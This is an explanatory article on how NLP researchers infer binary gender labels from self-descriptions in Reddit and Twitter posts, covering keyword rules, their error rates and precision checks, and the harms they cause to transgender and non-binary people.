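# Inferring gender from self-descriptions in user text, and the harms of binary gender labels in NLP datasets

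## What a gender label in a text dataset records

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) collect posts in bulk from sites such as Reddit, where most accounts don't state a gender. Many of them infer gender by searching the posts for self-descriptions, such as "I am a guy", and recording each writer as male or female when a phrase matches. They use the labels to study how people write and to train and test language models.

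A binary gender label allows only the values male and female, sometimes with "unknown" for everyone else. A column headed "gender" often leaves unclear what its labels describe, which people need to know before they can judge whether the labels are right.

### Four things one column can hold

Robin, an invented Reddit user, has "female" on their birth certificate. Robin is non-binary, meaning that their gender is not only man or only woman. Most of their posts are about powerlifting, and other forum members assume they are a man and call them "bro". In 2019, before settling on the word "non-binary", Robin wrote, "I'm a girl and I can't find a belt that fits."

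A researcher who builds a dataset from that forum could fill in Robin's row in four ways.

| What the column holds | Where the value comes from | Robin's value |
|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded at birth | A birth certificate, or a question about it | Female |
| Gender identity | Robin's own account of their gender today | Non-binary |
| Perceived gender | The guess of a reader or a program | Male |
| The words used | A post from 2019 | "girl" |

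All four values are accurate records of something. They disagree because they answer different questions.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) use "sex" to refer generally to biological attributes such as chromosomes and genitals. Birth certificates usually reduce these to male or female, although intersex people have bodies or chromosomes that fit neither category neatly. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, non-binary or something else. Perceived gender is the gender that other people or a program attribute to someone. In speech research, the field of Sanchez and colleagues, this guess is based on a voice. With text, it is based on a username, a topic or a writing style. They argue that the only way to know a person's gender is to ask.

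The words in Robin's post are harder to classify. They are Robin's own, but they weren't an answer to a question. "Girl" may have referred to Robin's identity in 2019 or to their sex, or it may just have been the quickest way to explain a problem with a belt. The post also has a date, which a "gender" column normally lacks.

Researchers often skip these distinctions. Sanchez and colleagues read 107 papers on sex or gender in speech, published between 2013 and 2023 at Interspeech, a large speech technology conference. Of these papers, 73.8% did not define gender, 80.4% did not separate it from sex, and 82% never mentioned perceived gender. Gender was treated as binary in 86%, mostly because the available datasets did the same. These figures come from one speech conference, so they are only a rough guide to practice in text research.

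### Why researchers want the label

A dataset label is a value that someone attaches to an item so that people or programs can sort by it. In a spam dataset, each email has the label "spam" or "not spam". In a dataset of posts, the gender label usually applies to the writer and carries over to all of that writer's posts, so a mistake about one person can mislabel thousands of posts.

A gender label can come from the person it describes, from hired annotators who guess, or from software. Sanchez and colleagues recommend that researchers who cannot ask the people in a dataset describe the labels as perceived gender. A label also depends on the options offered. In 2021, people who donated recordings to the English part of Common Voice, a public collection of speech, could give their gender only as female or male. By early 2024 the project had added "transgender", "non-binary" and "don't wish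 to say".

Researchers often want a gender label to study differences in language, for instance whether men and women describe the same illness in different words. Developers may also want the label to adapt a chatbot or recommendation system to its user.

A third use is measuring bias. An auditor who suspects that a content filter removes women's posts more often than men's needs to know which posts were written by women and which by men. Much of the research on bias in language models looks instead at associations inside the model, such as the occupations and adjectives it links to men and to women. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) reviews that work and finds that most of it deals with two genders.

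The last reason is to correct a skewed sample. Suppose women wrote a third of the posts in a collection but make up half of the population a researcher wants to describe. Counting each woman's posts 1.5 times and each man's 0.75 times restores the balance, since 1/3 × 1.5 and 2/3 × 0.75 both equal 1/2. Polling organisations routinely weight their samples this way. The Pew Research Center, for example, weights its US national panel by gender, race, education and other traits, as it explains in *About 5% of young adults in the U.S. say their gender is...* (2022).

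Which of Robin's four values a researcher needs depends on the use. In a study of online harassment, perceived gender may matter most, because strangers react to the person they imagine. If census figures for men and women come from a question about sex, a researcher who weights data to them needs answers to the same question. Sometimes none of the usual columns fits. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of vocal pitch. People who went through a testosterone puberty tend to have lower voices, and that group includes most cisgender men (men whose recorded sex was male), many transgender men, some transgender women and many non-binary people.

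### Terms for people and for harms

A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex recorded at birth, while a cisgender person's matches it. A woman recorded as male at birth is transgender, and she is also a woman, so a binary label can be correct for many transgender people.

The term "non-binary" covers every gender identity that is not only man or only woman, including having no gender. Many non-binary people call themselves transgender and others do not, which is one reason counts of the two groups overlap. Dev and colleagues note that these English-language terms do not accurately describe some identities outside the West, such as the Muxes of Oaxaca in Mexico.

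A gender-fluid person's gender identity changes over time, so the same writer could truthfully post "I'm a woman" in March and "I'm a guy" in June.

Misgendering means referring to someone, or classifying them, as a gender that is not theirs. For example, a dataset builder who labels Robin as male misgenders them. It can happen by accident or on purpose. Dev and colleagues also count a form that offers only male and female as misgendering, because non-binary users have to misgender themselves to complete the form.

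Bias researchers commonly distinguish representational harm from allocational harm. Representational harm comes from portraying a group wrongly or treating it as if it did not exist. Dev and colleagues' example of such erasure is Genderify, a service that claimed to identify a person's gender from a name, email address or username, and sorted people into only two categories. Allocational harm comes from giving a group less of a resource, a service or an opportunity. Non-binary people whom Dev and colleagues surveyed said, for example, that an insurer's software could reject a claim because the diagnosis does not "match" the patient's recorded gender.

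### How many people are transgender or non-binary

Survey answers depend a good deal on the question asked. *How Many Adults and Youth Identify as Transgender in the United States?* (2025), by Herman and Flores of the Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives the most detailed recent American estimate, using health surveys from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.* reports the polling company Gallup's 2025 interviews. *LGBTQ+ Adults in the United States*, published in August 2026 by the HRC Foundation, the research arm of the advocacy group Human Rights Campaign, draws on the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey. Statistics Canada has national census figures.

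| Source | Who answered, and when | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herman and Flores | US adults, 2021–2023 | "Do you consider yourself to be transgender?" If yes: male-to-female, female-to-male or gender nonconforming | 0.8% transgender, about a third of them non-binary |
| Pew Research Center | 10,188 US adults, May 2022 | Sex at birth; then "a man, a woman, nonbinary or in some other way"; then a check on any mismatch | 1.6% transgender or non-binary |
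| Gallup | Over 13,000 US adults, 2025 | One question: heterosexual, lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or something else | About 1.1% transgender |
| HRC Foundation | US adults, 2.45 million responses, 2021–2024 | Sex at birth; then male, female, transgender or "none of these" | 2.34% transgender or "gender-expansive" |
| Statistics Canada | People aged 15 and over, May 2021 | Sex at birth; then gender as male, female or a written answer | 0.33%: 0.19% transgender, 0.14% non-binary |

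Question wording explains part of the spread among the American figures. A non-binary person who does not use the word transgender would answer no to the question behind Herman and Flores's estimate and be counted as cisgender. Pew offered "nonbinary" as an answer and counted everyone who chose it. Gallup asked about sexual orientation and gender identity in a single question, so its 1.1% leaves out non-binary people who picked another answer. In separate results from February 2025, Gallup estimated that between 1% and 2% of American adults are non-binary.

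The HRC Foundation's figure, which Assigned Media's *Journal Club* (2026) quotes as 2.34%, is the highest and the hardest to interpret. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Phase 3.2 of Census Bureau Survey Questions Now Include SOGI* (2021) gives the survey's second question as "Do you currently describe yourself as male, female or transgender?" People could choose only one answer, so a transgender woman had to pick between "female" and "transgender". The HRC Foundation counted everyone whose answer differed from their sex at birth, including those who chose "none of these".

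That last group is large. Pao, Julian and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Differences in Responses to a Two-Step Gender Identity Measure*, analysed the same survey's 2022 data and found 7,105 people who answered "none of these", 2,553 who answered "transgender" and 887 who gave the sex opposite to the one recorded at birth. People who answered "none of these" were older on average than those who answered "transgender" (42 against 36), and more of them described themselves as straight (34% against 5%). Pao and colleagues could not tell why people chose their answers. Some of the "none of these" group may be non-binary, and some may have been objecting to the question.

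Small mistakes also matter more when the group is small. If a sample of 10,000 adults includes 100 transgender people, and one in 200 cisgender people ticks the wrong box for sex, about 50 cisgender people will be counted as transgender, inflating the group by half. Pew's researchers added their follow-up check for this reason, and the Census Bureau used one too.

Canada's much lower figure comes from a census whose question was about "this person's gender", so one member of a household could answer for the rest. A teenager or lodger who had not told whoever filled in the form about their gender would be missing from the figure. Canadians may also differ from Americans, and the figures alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

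The surveys agree that transgender identity is more common among younger adults. Herman and Flores estimated that 2.7% of Americans aged 18 to 24 were transgender, compared with 0.3% of those aged 65 and over. Pew found that 5.1% of adults under 30 were transgender or non-binary, with 2.0% transgender men or women and 3.0% non-binary (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

For a general sample of American adults, Pew's 1.6% is the most useful base rate because its question covered both transgender and non-binary people and included a check for errors. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 would include about 160 such people, compared with 80 using the figure from Herman and Flores's narrower question. If everyone in the sample were under 30, Pew's figures would give about 510, of whom roughly 300 would be non-binary and could not be labeled correctly in a two-value column. None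 of these surveys sampled the users of a particular website, so the rate on a forum could be well outside this range.

Newer American figures may be slow to arrive. Watermark Out News (2026), citing the Williams Institute, reports that 338 federal data collections dropped their gender identity measures during the first year of the second Trump administration. The Household Pulse Survey also dropped its gender identity questions.

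Robin is one of the 160. A program that searches the powerlifting forum for phrases like "I'm a girl" would find the 2019 post and record "female", but would skip lifters who never mention their gender. What do such rules get wrong, and what harm does that cause?

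## How keyword rules turn "I am a guy" into a gender label

A program that finds a post like Robin's usually relies on a regular expression, a formula that specifies which strings of characters match. For example, it can treat "I am" and "I'm" as interchangeable, or accept any two-digit number. A keyword rule pairs such a pattern with a label. Labels assigned this way are distant labels, which come from a rule of thumb and not from an annotator or the person concerned.

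Researchers like these rules because they take little time and computing power. Emmery, Miotto and colleagues (2024) point out in *SOBR* that a pipeline of this kind runs within a day on consumer hardware, and that models trained on the resulting labels have performed as well as models trained on carefully collected ones. "I am a guy" is an easy case, but people describe themselves in many other ways, and they also write "I'm a girl" when they are joking, quoting someone or playing a character. Rule writers have to decide which phrases to accept and what to do with a writer who matches both genders.

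### Eight words and a threshold

In *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings*, Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020) built separate word embeddings for groups such as women, atheists and Canadians. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent how people use a word. The team started with about 1.4 billion Reddit posts written by 13.2 million users from 2007 to 2015.

The team hand-sorted a random sample of 132 statements that began with phrases such as "i am a" or "i am an". In 36%, the writer clearly gave an age, religion, gender, occupation or location. Another 34% contained descriptions that were hard to categorise, such as "i am a lazy person", and the remaining 30% concerned things like diets, hobbies, politics and sexual orientation. A rule that accepted whatever came after "I am a" would therefore have collected mostly statements that were no use for the labels the team wanted.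 Even a statement with a gender word could be hard to categorise, such as "i am a big guy".

They chose eight words for gender. Writers who call themselves a "boy", "man", "male" or "guy" count as male, and those who call themselves a "girl", "woman", "female" or "gal" count as female. Robin's post about the belt matches "girl".

Some users matched both lists. Welch and colleagues kept the majority label if the other gender made up less than a fifth of a user's matches, and otherwise deleted the user. A user with 12 matches for "guy" and 2 for "girl" would be labeled male, because the minority share is 2/14, or 14%. A user with 10 matches for "guy" and 3 for "girl" would be deleted, because the share is 3/13, or 23%.

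Because the threshold is a proportion, one stray match is more likely to exclude a user who has few matches. A user with five matches for "guy" and one for "girl" is kept, because the "girl" match is only 17% of the total. If the same user had four matches for "guy", the "girl" match would be exactly 20%, and the rule would exclude them because the share must be below 20%.

A threshold like this works well if the minority matches are mistakes, such as a joke or a song lyric, but it ignores dates. Someone who wrote "I'm a guy" 12 times up to 2012 and "I'm a woman" twice in 2015 is labeled male, although the later posts are probably a better guide to how that person would answer now.

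Anyone who matches neither list gets the label "unknown". Welch and colleagues describe three ways to end up there:

- The user stated a gender that the dataset includes, but in words that the pattern missed.
- The user stated a gender that the dataset does not include.
- The user never stated a gender.

If Robin had written only "I'm non-binary", they would share a label with a man who had never brought up the subject.

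The rules give a gender label to at most 3 to 4% of the 13.2 million users. Welch and colleagues mention that 2,253 of their users also appear in an earlier Reddit dataset, and that these make up 0.5% of everyone for whom they found at least one of four attributes (age, gender, religion and location). That implies between 400,000 and 500,000 users with any attribute, and those with a gender label are a subset of them. Gender was unknown for only 10% of the 61,627 users in the main sample, but that sample included only users for whom the rules had found at least two of the four attributes.

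The team also checked the labels by hand for 100 users. Annotators read all of each user's posts that had matched the rules and wrote down the user's age, religion, gender and location as they understood them. Where the rules had assigned a value, it agreed with the annotators' value 94% of the time for gender and for location, 96% for age and 78% for religion.

This kind of check estimates precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, by treating a reader's judgement as the truth. Users labelled "unknown" did not affect the score, and Welch and colleagues expect that a person reading the posts could have labelled many of these users. They also say that nobody can know the true values. Robin's label would have counted as correct, because an annotator who saw only the belt post would also have written "female".

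Welch and colleagues acknowledge that their approach excludes transgender, gender-fluid and many non-binary people, and may misgender others. "Excludes" is a little too strong for transgender people, since a transgender man who writes "I am a man" matches the rule like any other man. Welch and colleagues also say that their labels do not refer to biological sex, and that people who don't want others to identify them are less likely to make such statements.

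### Word lists, tags and flairs

*RedDust* (Tigunova, Yates and colleagues, 2020) labelled more than 300,000 Reddit users by profession, hobby, family status, age and gender. About 54,900 of them have a gender label. The text pattern for gender is "I am" or "I'm", then an optional "a", then a word from one of two lists. The list for women is "woman", "female", "girl", "lady", "wife", "mother" and "sister", and the list for men is "man", "male", "boy", "husband", "father" and "brother". Neither list includes "guy", so a user who writes "I am a guy" gets no gender label from that sentence.

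The gender word has to come immediately after a phrase like "I am a", so "I am a great mother" does not match. Tigunova and colleagues chose this rule to avoid matching sentences like "I'm a far cry from a mother", and accepted that it would miss some genuine self-descriptions.

In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) studied how 13,000 users of r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict, judge each other. They changed Welch and colleagues' script to allow an adjective before the gender word, so that "I am a quiet man" counts as male.

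The looser pattern could also match words that begin with "man", labeling people who write "I am a manager" or "I am a manly girl" as men. Plepi and colleagues adjusted the pattern to exclude both. The usual way to do this is to require the word to end after "man". The researchers labeled 2,280 users as men and 3,392 as women, leaving 58% without a gender label.

Reddit users also write tags that combine a number for age with a letter for gender, as in "I (34F) had an argument with my husband (36M)". In RedDust, a tag counts only if it is in round or square brackets and comes directly after "I", "I'm" or "me". The position matters because posts often contain tags for other people, such as the husband in this example.

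Tag rules can miss many self-descriptions. In *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$!!*, Cannon, Crouse and colleagues (2021) studied 1,966 posts from two advice forums. Their script looked for two digits and a letter, then checked the characters just before them for "I", "me" or "my". It found an age or gender for 653 posts, or 33%, while the researchers found one for 77% by reading the posts. Even then, a writer who mentioned a husband stayed "unknown" unless the post also contained a clear statement about the writer.

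Emmery and colleagues accept only tags such as "(34F)" as evidence of gender. Their corpus, SOBR, contains 235 million Reddit posts from 2021 and 2022, with labels for age, gender, nationality, personality and political leaning. They argue that loose patterns produce more errors in messy online writing, and give the example "Sometimes I think I'm a girl", part of which exactly matches "I'm a girl". They had found this sentence in earlier work on Twitter, where extra filters solved only part of the problem. Almost nobody writes a tag by accident, so the main remaining source of error is people who lie about themselves.

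Next to each gender label, SOBR also stores the matched text, such as "Me (32M)", along with the post, the forum and the month. A researcher could use these to see that a label came from a single tag in 2021, which a "gender" column alone would not show. The drawback of using tags is that the letter has to be M or F. Emmery and colleagues list non-binary gender among the attributes for future versions.

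The table applies the four rules, as their authors describe them, to six short examples.

| What the user writes | Welch and colleagues | Tigunova and colleagues | Plepi and colleagues | Emmery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a guy" | Male | No label | Male | No label |
| "I'm a girl and I can't find a belt that fits" | Female | Female | Female | No label |
| "I am a quiet man" | No label | No label | Male | No label |
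| "Me (32M)" | No label | Male | Male | Male |
| "Sometimes I think I'm a girl" | Female | Female | Female | No label |
| "I'm non-binary" | No label | No label | No label | No label |

Tigunova and colleagues also took labels from flairs, short texts that Reddit users can display next to their names in a particular forum, often chosen from a menu. On r/AskMen and r/AskWomen the flair can give the user's gender, and on r/tall and r/short it is pink, blue or "other". Flairs avoid most grammatical problems, since a flair that reads "female" is not part of a sentence about a dream or a third person.

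The flairs on r/AskMen and r/AskWomen included "trans", but the gender attribute in RedDust has only two values. Tigunova and colleagues do not explain what they did with users who had chosen that flair. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025), a study of how well software can identify the author of a text, has a separate category for trans users. Its gender data come from nine forums, including r/asktransgender, r/mtf and r/ftm, and cover 2,842 men, 2,991 women and 1,149 people under the label "trans\*". The researchers removed anyone whose flair pointed to more than one label, so a transgender woman whose flair mentions both facts is either in the "trans\*" group or excluded. Transgender people make up 16% of the sample because of the forums chosen, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common they are on Reddit.

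The share of men also varies between datasets. Emmery and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center report that put Reddit's users at 67% male, while SOBR is 57% male. Most of the users that Welch and colleagues labelled were men, but women are the majority in RedDust and make up 60% of the labelled users in the study by Plepi and colleagues. The choice of forum explains some of this, since advice forums attract more women. The word list may also contribute, because a rule without "guy" probably misses more men than women. Tigunova and colleagues warn that their figures do not reflect Reddit's real population.

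### False positives and how to remove them

A false positive is a match that should not have produced a label. Tigunova and colleagues give the fullest list of them, and their fixes show what it takes to remove each kind.

Keyword rules can mislabel people who are role-playing. In a forum for an online game, "I am a priest looking for a guild" describes a character, and a man who plays a female elf may write "I'm a girl" about his character. Rewording the pattern would not help, because the sentence is grammatically identical to a sincere one. Tigunova and colleagues instead went through the 500 forums with the most users and discarded every post from the ones about gaming, fantasy and virtual reality. This also removed sincere self-descriptions posted there, and it left in role play from smaller forums.

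Quotation causes a similar problem. In *she said "I am a mother"*, the quoted words describe someone other than the writer. The fix was to discard any post that contained quotation marks, but this removes even long posts that contain one quoted remark and a clear statement about the writer. Many people also leave out quotation marks when they type quickly, and those sentences still match the rule.

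Dreams and other imaginary situations are harder to catch. "I dreamed I am a mother" contains the words the rule is meant to find. A rule could reject a match if "dreamed", "think" or "if" came shortly before it, but people have many ways to mark something as unreal. Tigunova and colleagues concluded that such cases are hard to avoid automatically and that someone has to read the extracted posts.

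"I am a boy scout" fails for a different reason. "Boy" is on the list and appears as a complete word in the right place, but it is only the first half of a longer noun. Tigunova and colleagues grouped this example with the dreams and left it to manual checking. But they had already solved a very similar problem for family status, where "single" kept turning up in phrases like "single player" and "single bed". They accepted the word only before punctuation, a conjunction or one of a few approved words such as "father".

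The same restriction on gender words would reject "I am a boy scout". Robin's sentence would still match, because "girl" comes before "and". But the rule would also reject real self-descriptions, such as "I'm a girl trying to find a belt".

To estimate the remaining false positives, Tigunova and colleagues took 50 labelled posts for each attribute and asked three annotators whether the label matched what the user had asserted. For gender, the majority rejected 2 of the 50, a precision of 0.96. With a sample this small, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere between about 86% and 99%. The annotators were also judging the sentence rather than the person, so a sincere "I'm a girl" from Robin would pass.

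Rules for conflicting matches remove some of the remaining false positives, because a false match often contradicts a user's other posts. Tigunova et al. and Emmery et al. excluded anyone with two different values for gender. Plepi et al. required one gender to make up at least 80% of a user's matches, almost the same threshold that Welch et al. used.

| A user's matches | Welch and colleagues | Plepi and colleagues | Tigunova and colleagues; Emmery and colleagues |
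|---|---|---|---|
| 12 male, 2 female | Male | Male | Deleted |
| 10 male, 3 female | Deleted | No label | Deleted |
| 4 male, 1 female | Deleted | Male | Deleted |

The strict version makes each label more reliable but excludes more users, especially talkative ones. If one match in 50 gives the wrong gender and these errors are independent, someone with two matches has about a 4% chance of a conflict, while someone with 20 has a 33% chance. Under the one-fifth threshold, the person with 20 matches would be excluded only if at least four were wrong, which would happen less than once in a thousand cases.

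These rules treat everyone as having one gender and any contradiction as noise. But both sets of matches may be true for a person whose gender has changed or changes over time. The strict rule removes that person from the dataset, and the threshold rule either does the same or keeps the more frequent label.

### Rules from 2025 and 2026

Keyword rules are still in use. Chang, Patel and Razi (2026), in *Adolescence to Adulthood Online*, searched 652 million Reddit posts for writers aged 24 or under who had stated their age and gender. They started from the RedDust patterns and added looser phrases, such as "As a daughter" and the unbracketed "I am 21M from". Removing bots and spam left 443,856 posts by 12,792 authors.

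Chang and colleagues used a pattern instead of a model to identify gender, because a model might rely on hidden associations when they wanted only explicit statements, and because a pattern lets readers see exactly who was included and why. They also decided against a non-binary category, reasoning that non-binary, genderqueer and gender-fluid people describe themselves in extremely diverse ways, which makes detection unreliable.

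That difficulty is real, but it only affects how many people a rule would miss. A short list of terms would still find some of them, and the male and female patterns miss many people too.

Chang and colleagues also kept users who stated conflicting genders, because a person's stated gender can change. They report that only 5 of the 12,792 users, or 0.04%, indicated a change. Their patterns cover only two genders, so a teenager who went from "I'm a girl" to "I'm non-binary" would probably not be counted.

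Some recent rules have more than two values. *AskDoc* (2025), a study of disparities in healthcare, searches the title and text of each post for words in four groups: male, female, non-binary (with terms such as "agender" and "bigender") and trans (with terms such as "MtF"). It labels posts with none of these words "unknown". If each post can have only one value, a user who says he is a transgender man must be labeled either "male" or "trans". *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues, 2025), which annotates more than 400 million pieces of text, replaces a handmade word list with vocabulary from Wikipedia.

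Other rules don't require the writer to say "I am". *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025) describes a search of Twitter biographies for pronouns and gendered words. "She/her", "queen" and "aunt" count as signs of a woman, and "he/him", "king" and "uncle" as signs of a man. "She/they" also counts as a sign of a woman and "he/they" as a sign of a man, so a non-binary person who lists either pair gets a binary label.

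Biographies are mostly about their owners, so it is more reasonable to drop the "I am" requirement there than in a forum post. But they also mention families. "Proud girl dad" and "husband of an amazing woman" each contain a word from both lists. The researchers used these labels as the ground truth (the answers assumed to be correct) for testing a program that guesses gender from names, so any mistakes in the labels would distort the program's measured accuracy.

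A newer approach uses a language model to read the post. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, studied whether users of r/AmItheAsshole judge people of their own gender more kindly. They first ran a regular expression over 456,200 posts and found many false positives. For instance, it labeled the writer of "I'm 24" a 24-year-old man, presumably because the "m" in "I'm" is next to the number and looks like the tag "M24".

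They then asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, to extract the writer's age and gender from the same posts. The model made different mistakes. It sometimes guessed when a post didn't state the writer's age or gender, for example answering "male" because of the phrase "my husband", and it sometimes failed to identify the writer in a story with many characters.

Hou and colleagues therefore kept a label only if both methods found the same age and gender. That left 119,063 posts, about a quarter of the total. They also required each user to give the same gender every time and a birth year that varied by no more than one year. The final set has 72,921 women and 32,455 men, together 4% of the 2.4 million users in the data.

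Requiring the regular expression and the model to agree is sensible because they will rarely make the same error about the same post. The regular expression may fail on an apostrophe, while the model may guess gender from a mention of a husband. Agreement can't remove errors that both methods share, such as accepting a made-up "(29F)" at the top of a made-up story. The labels are also binary, which Hou and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, noting that the two genders dominate the data.

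*Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (Doan, Russo and De Francisci Morales, 2026) studied 12,747 posts from a support forum for people whose relatives or friends had come to believe in the QAnon conspiracy theory, and controlled for each writer's gender. It first labeled gender using patterns adapted from RedDust, with "guy" added to the list of male words, then used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to infer a gender for posts that did not state one.

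Before relying on the model, Doan and colleagues tested it on posts where the patterns had found a gender. They hid the words that gave the answer away and compared the model's predictions with the patterns' labels. The model had an F1 score of 0.70 for gender and 0.95 for the writer's relationship to the believer. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of people in a category whom the method puts there, and its maximum is 1. Random guessing between two equally common genders would score about 0.5.

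The gender variable in their analysis therefore records a self-description for some writers and gender as perceived by a program for others. The test also covered only people who had stated their gender somewhere in the post. People who leave it out may write differently, so the model could be more or less accurate on the posts where Doan and colleagues used it.

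## What checks of the rules' accuracy show and leave out

Welch and colleagues' 94% and Tigunova and colleagues' 0.96 both estimate precision, so they cover only people who received a label. Recall also counts the people a rule missed, as does coverage, which is the share of all users who receive any label.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 members and a keyword rule produces these results.

| Members | Labelled male | Labelled female | No label |
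|---|---|---|---|
| 600 men | 57 | 1 | 542 |
| 380 women | 2 | 38 | 340 |
| 20 non-binary people | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The rule labels 60 people male, and 57 of them are men, so its precision for "male" is 95%. Precision for "female" is also 95% (38 of 40). Recall is only 9.5% for men (57 of 600) and 10% for women (38 of 380). The rule labels 100 of the 1,000 members, a coverage of 10%. Recall for non-binary people is zero, and better patterns for men and women would not change that, because the rule has no correct label for non-binary people.

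A rule with low recall can still produce a useful dataset. A researcher with millions of users can have enough data even if the rule misses nine in ten, provided that the people it finds resemble the people it misses.

Precision is also much easier to measure than recall, because someone only has to read posts by users the rule labelled, not by those it skipped. In *Understanding who uses Reddit*, Jagfeld, Lobban and colleagues (2021) searched for people who said that a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. They decided against measuring recall because only about 2% of people have the disorder and the accounts they had collected averaged more than 1,200 posts each. At those rates, finding 50 such people in a random sample would mean reading about 2,500 accounts, or three million posts. Non-binary people are about as rare, so measuring how many of them a rule misses would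 take a similar effort.

Cannon and colleagues had few enough posts to read them all, and they found 1,518 that stated the writer's age or gender. Their script had found 653 of these, a recall of about 43% if all its matches were correct.

### The Twitter check of 2017

The most detailed check of a keyword rule for gender predates all the Reddit datasets, and its lead author later built SOBR. For *Simple Queries as Distant Labels for Predicting Gender on Twitter*, Emmery, Chrupała and Daelemans (2017) searched on 6 March 2017 for tweets containing "I'm a" or "I am a" followed by a word such as "man", "woman", "girl", "guy" or "dude". The queries found 19,307 profiles, although Twitter's search tool covered only the previous week.

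Two annotators then looked at the full profiles of a random sample and recorded each person's gender. Their kappa was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, that would mean agreeing about 89% of the time. Emmery and colleagues kept the 1,456 profiles on which the annotators agreed. The labels from the queries matched the annotators' labels for 80.6% of these.

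They then looked at the mismatches and tried two remedies. Filters removed a profile if the matching tweet was a retweet or contained a quotation mark or colon. Other rules switched the label between male and female when the tweet contained a phrase suggesting the writer meant the opposite.

| Tweets filtered out | Profiles left | Agreement with annotators | Agreement after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
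| None | 1,456 | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Retweets | 1,109 | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| Retweets, quotation marks | 1,059 | 88.2% | 89.6% |
| Retweets, colons | 1,091 | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Retweets, quotation marks, colons | 1,045 | 88.5% | 90.0% |

Retweets caused about half of the errors. The query matches when a user retweets a stranger's "I'm a girl", even though the user has said nothing about themselves. Filtering out retweets cut wrong labels from about 282 to about 141, but also removed roughly 200 correct ones. The other two filters caught sentences such as "random guy: I'm a man" and raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

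The flip rules corrected about 16 more labels. They reversed the inferred gender when a tweet contained "according to" or "deep down" anywhere, or when words such as "feel like", "hoping", "guess" or "assume" came just before the match. "According to the Internet, I'm a girl" therefore counts as male, and "Don't just assume I'm a guy" counts as female.

Flipping the label works only if everyone who is not a man is a woman. A non-binary person could write "Don't just assume I'm a guy", and the rule would label them female. A transgender woman might write "Deep down I'm a girl" before she has told anyone else, and the rule would change her label from female, which is correct, to male. The annotators might have missed this error because her profile could still have looked like a man's.

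The 90% figure is probably a little too high. Emmery and colleagues wrote the filters and flip rules after studying the errors in this sample, then measured the improvement on the same sample, so some of the rules may suit it better than new tweets. The sample also excludes every profile on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest to label.

The hand-labelled profiles may not have been typical of the final dataset either. Emmery and colleagues say that filtering cut the full collection by 66%, from 19,307 profiles to 6,610. The same filters removed only 28% of the hand-labelled profiles, and the paper does not explain the difference.

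Emmery and colleagues also write that their method avoids including users who might not identify with the binary, and they suggest that later work could search for non-binary self-descriptions. But the method leaves out such users only if they never use any of the nine words, and Robin used one.

### A noisier case

In *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020) studied race. They searched Twitter profile descriptions for words such as "black", "white" and "Asian", and tested their rules on a new sample.

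Many of these words have other uses, so the researchers needed a way to recognise self-descriptions. They collected the words that people put after "I'm a" in 177 million profile descriptions, then scored profiles higher when such words appeared closer to the racial term. For example, "Black farmer" scores higher than "Black beans farmer".

They tuned the scoring on 400 hand-labelled descriptions and tested it on another 199, where it was right 72.4% of the time. On the tuning sample, 76.7% of the profiles that passed the cutoff were real self-descriptions. Filtering out other colours, plurals such as "white people", stock phrases such as "black sheep" and quoted text raised this to 86.8%.

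"I'm a guy" is much less ambiguous than "black", so a rule for gender should make fewer mistakes. But these results are a reason to be cautious about patterns that don't require "I'm a", such as the searches of Twitter biographies for "queen" or "uncle".

### A program trained on the labels

Emmery and colleagues also tested their keyword labels indirectly, by training a program to guess gender from tweets. If the program learned as much from these labels as from labels people had assigned by hand, the keyword labels would be good enough for training such a program.

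They used fastText, a simple program that sorts texts into categories, with 200 tweets by one person as each input. They deleted the tweets that matched the queries so that the program could not simply rely on phrases like "I'm a girl". For comparison, they trained the same program on two existing collections, one of 4,620 users labelled by crdworkers and one of 1,391 users labelled by hand. They tested each version on all three collections.

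| Tested on | Always answering "female" | Existing word list | Trained on crowdworkers' labels | Trained on hand labels | Trained on keyword labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' labels | 55.6% | 79.6% | 82.2% | 70.1% | 77.1% |
| Hand labels | 65.9% | 74.0% | 74.1% | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Keyword labels | 67.4% | 66.8% | 73.0% | 68.9% | 75.6% |
| Average | 63.0% | 73.5% | 76.4% | 70.4% | 75.0% |

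The version trained on keyword labels averaged 75.0%, compared with 76.4% for the version trained on crowdworkers' labels. That is a good result for labels that took so little time to collect. The queries took minutes, and downloading all the users' tweets took about 21 hours.

The test supports a narrower claim than "the labels are accurate". A program can learn average differences between two groups even if one label in ten is wrong, because scattered errors partly cancel out over thousands of users, but the people with wrong labels are still mislabeled. All three collections also label users only as men or women. A non-binary user could therefore affect the scores only if an annotator had already given them a binary label, and the program would then be marked correct for repeating that mistake.

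### Errors that annotators cannot find

Annotators can correct a rule's mistakes only if they have information that the rule does not use. In both Welch and colleagues' and Jagfeld and colleagues' studies, annotators saw only the posts that had matched the rules. Annotators who read those posts can catch jokes, quotations and phrases like "boy scout", but not a sincere sentence that gives a wrong or outdated impression of the writer.

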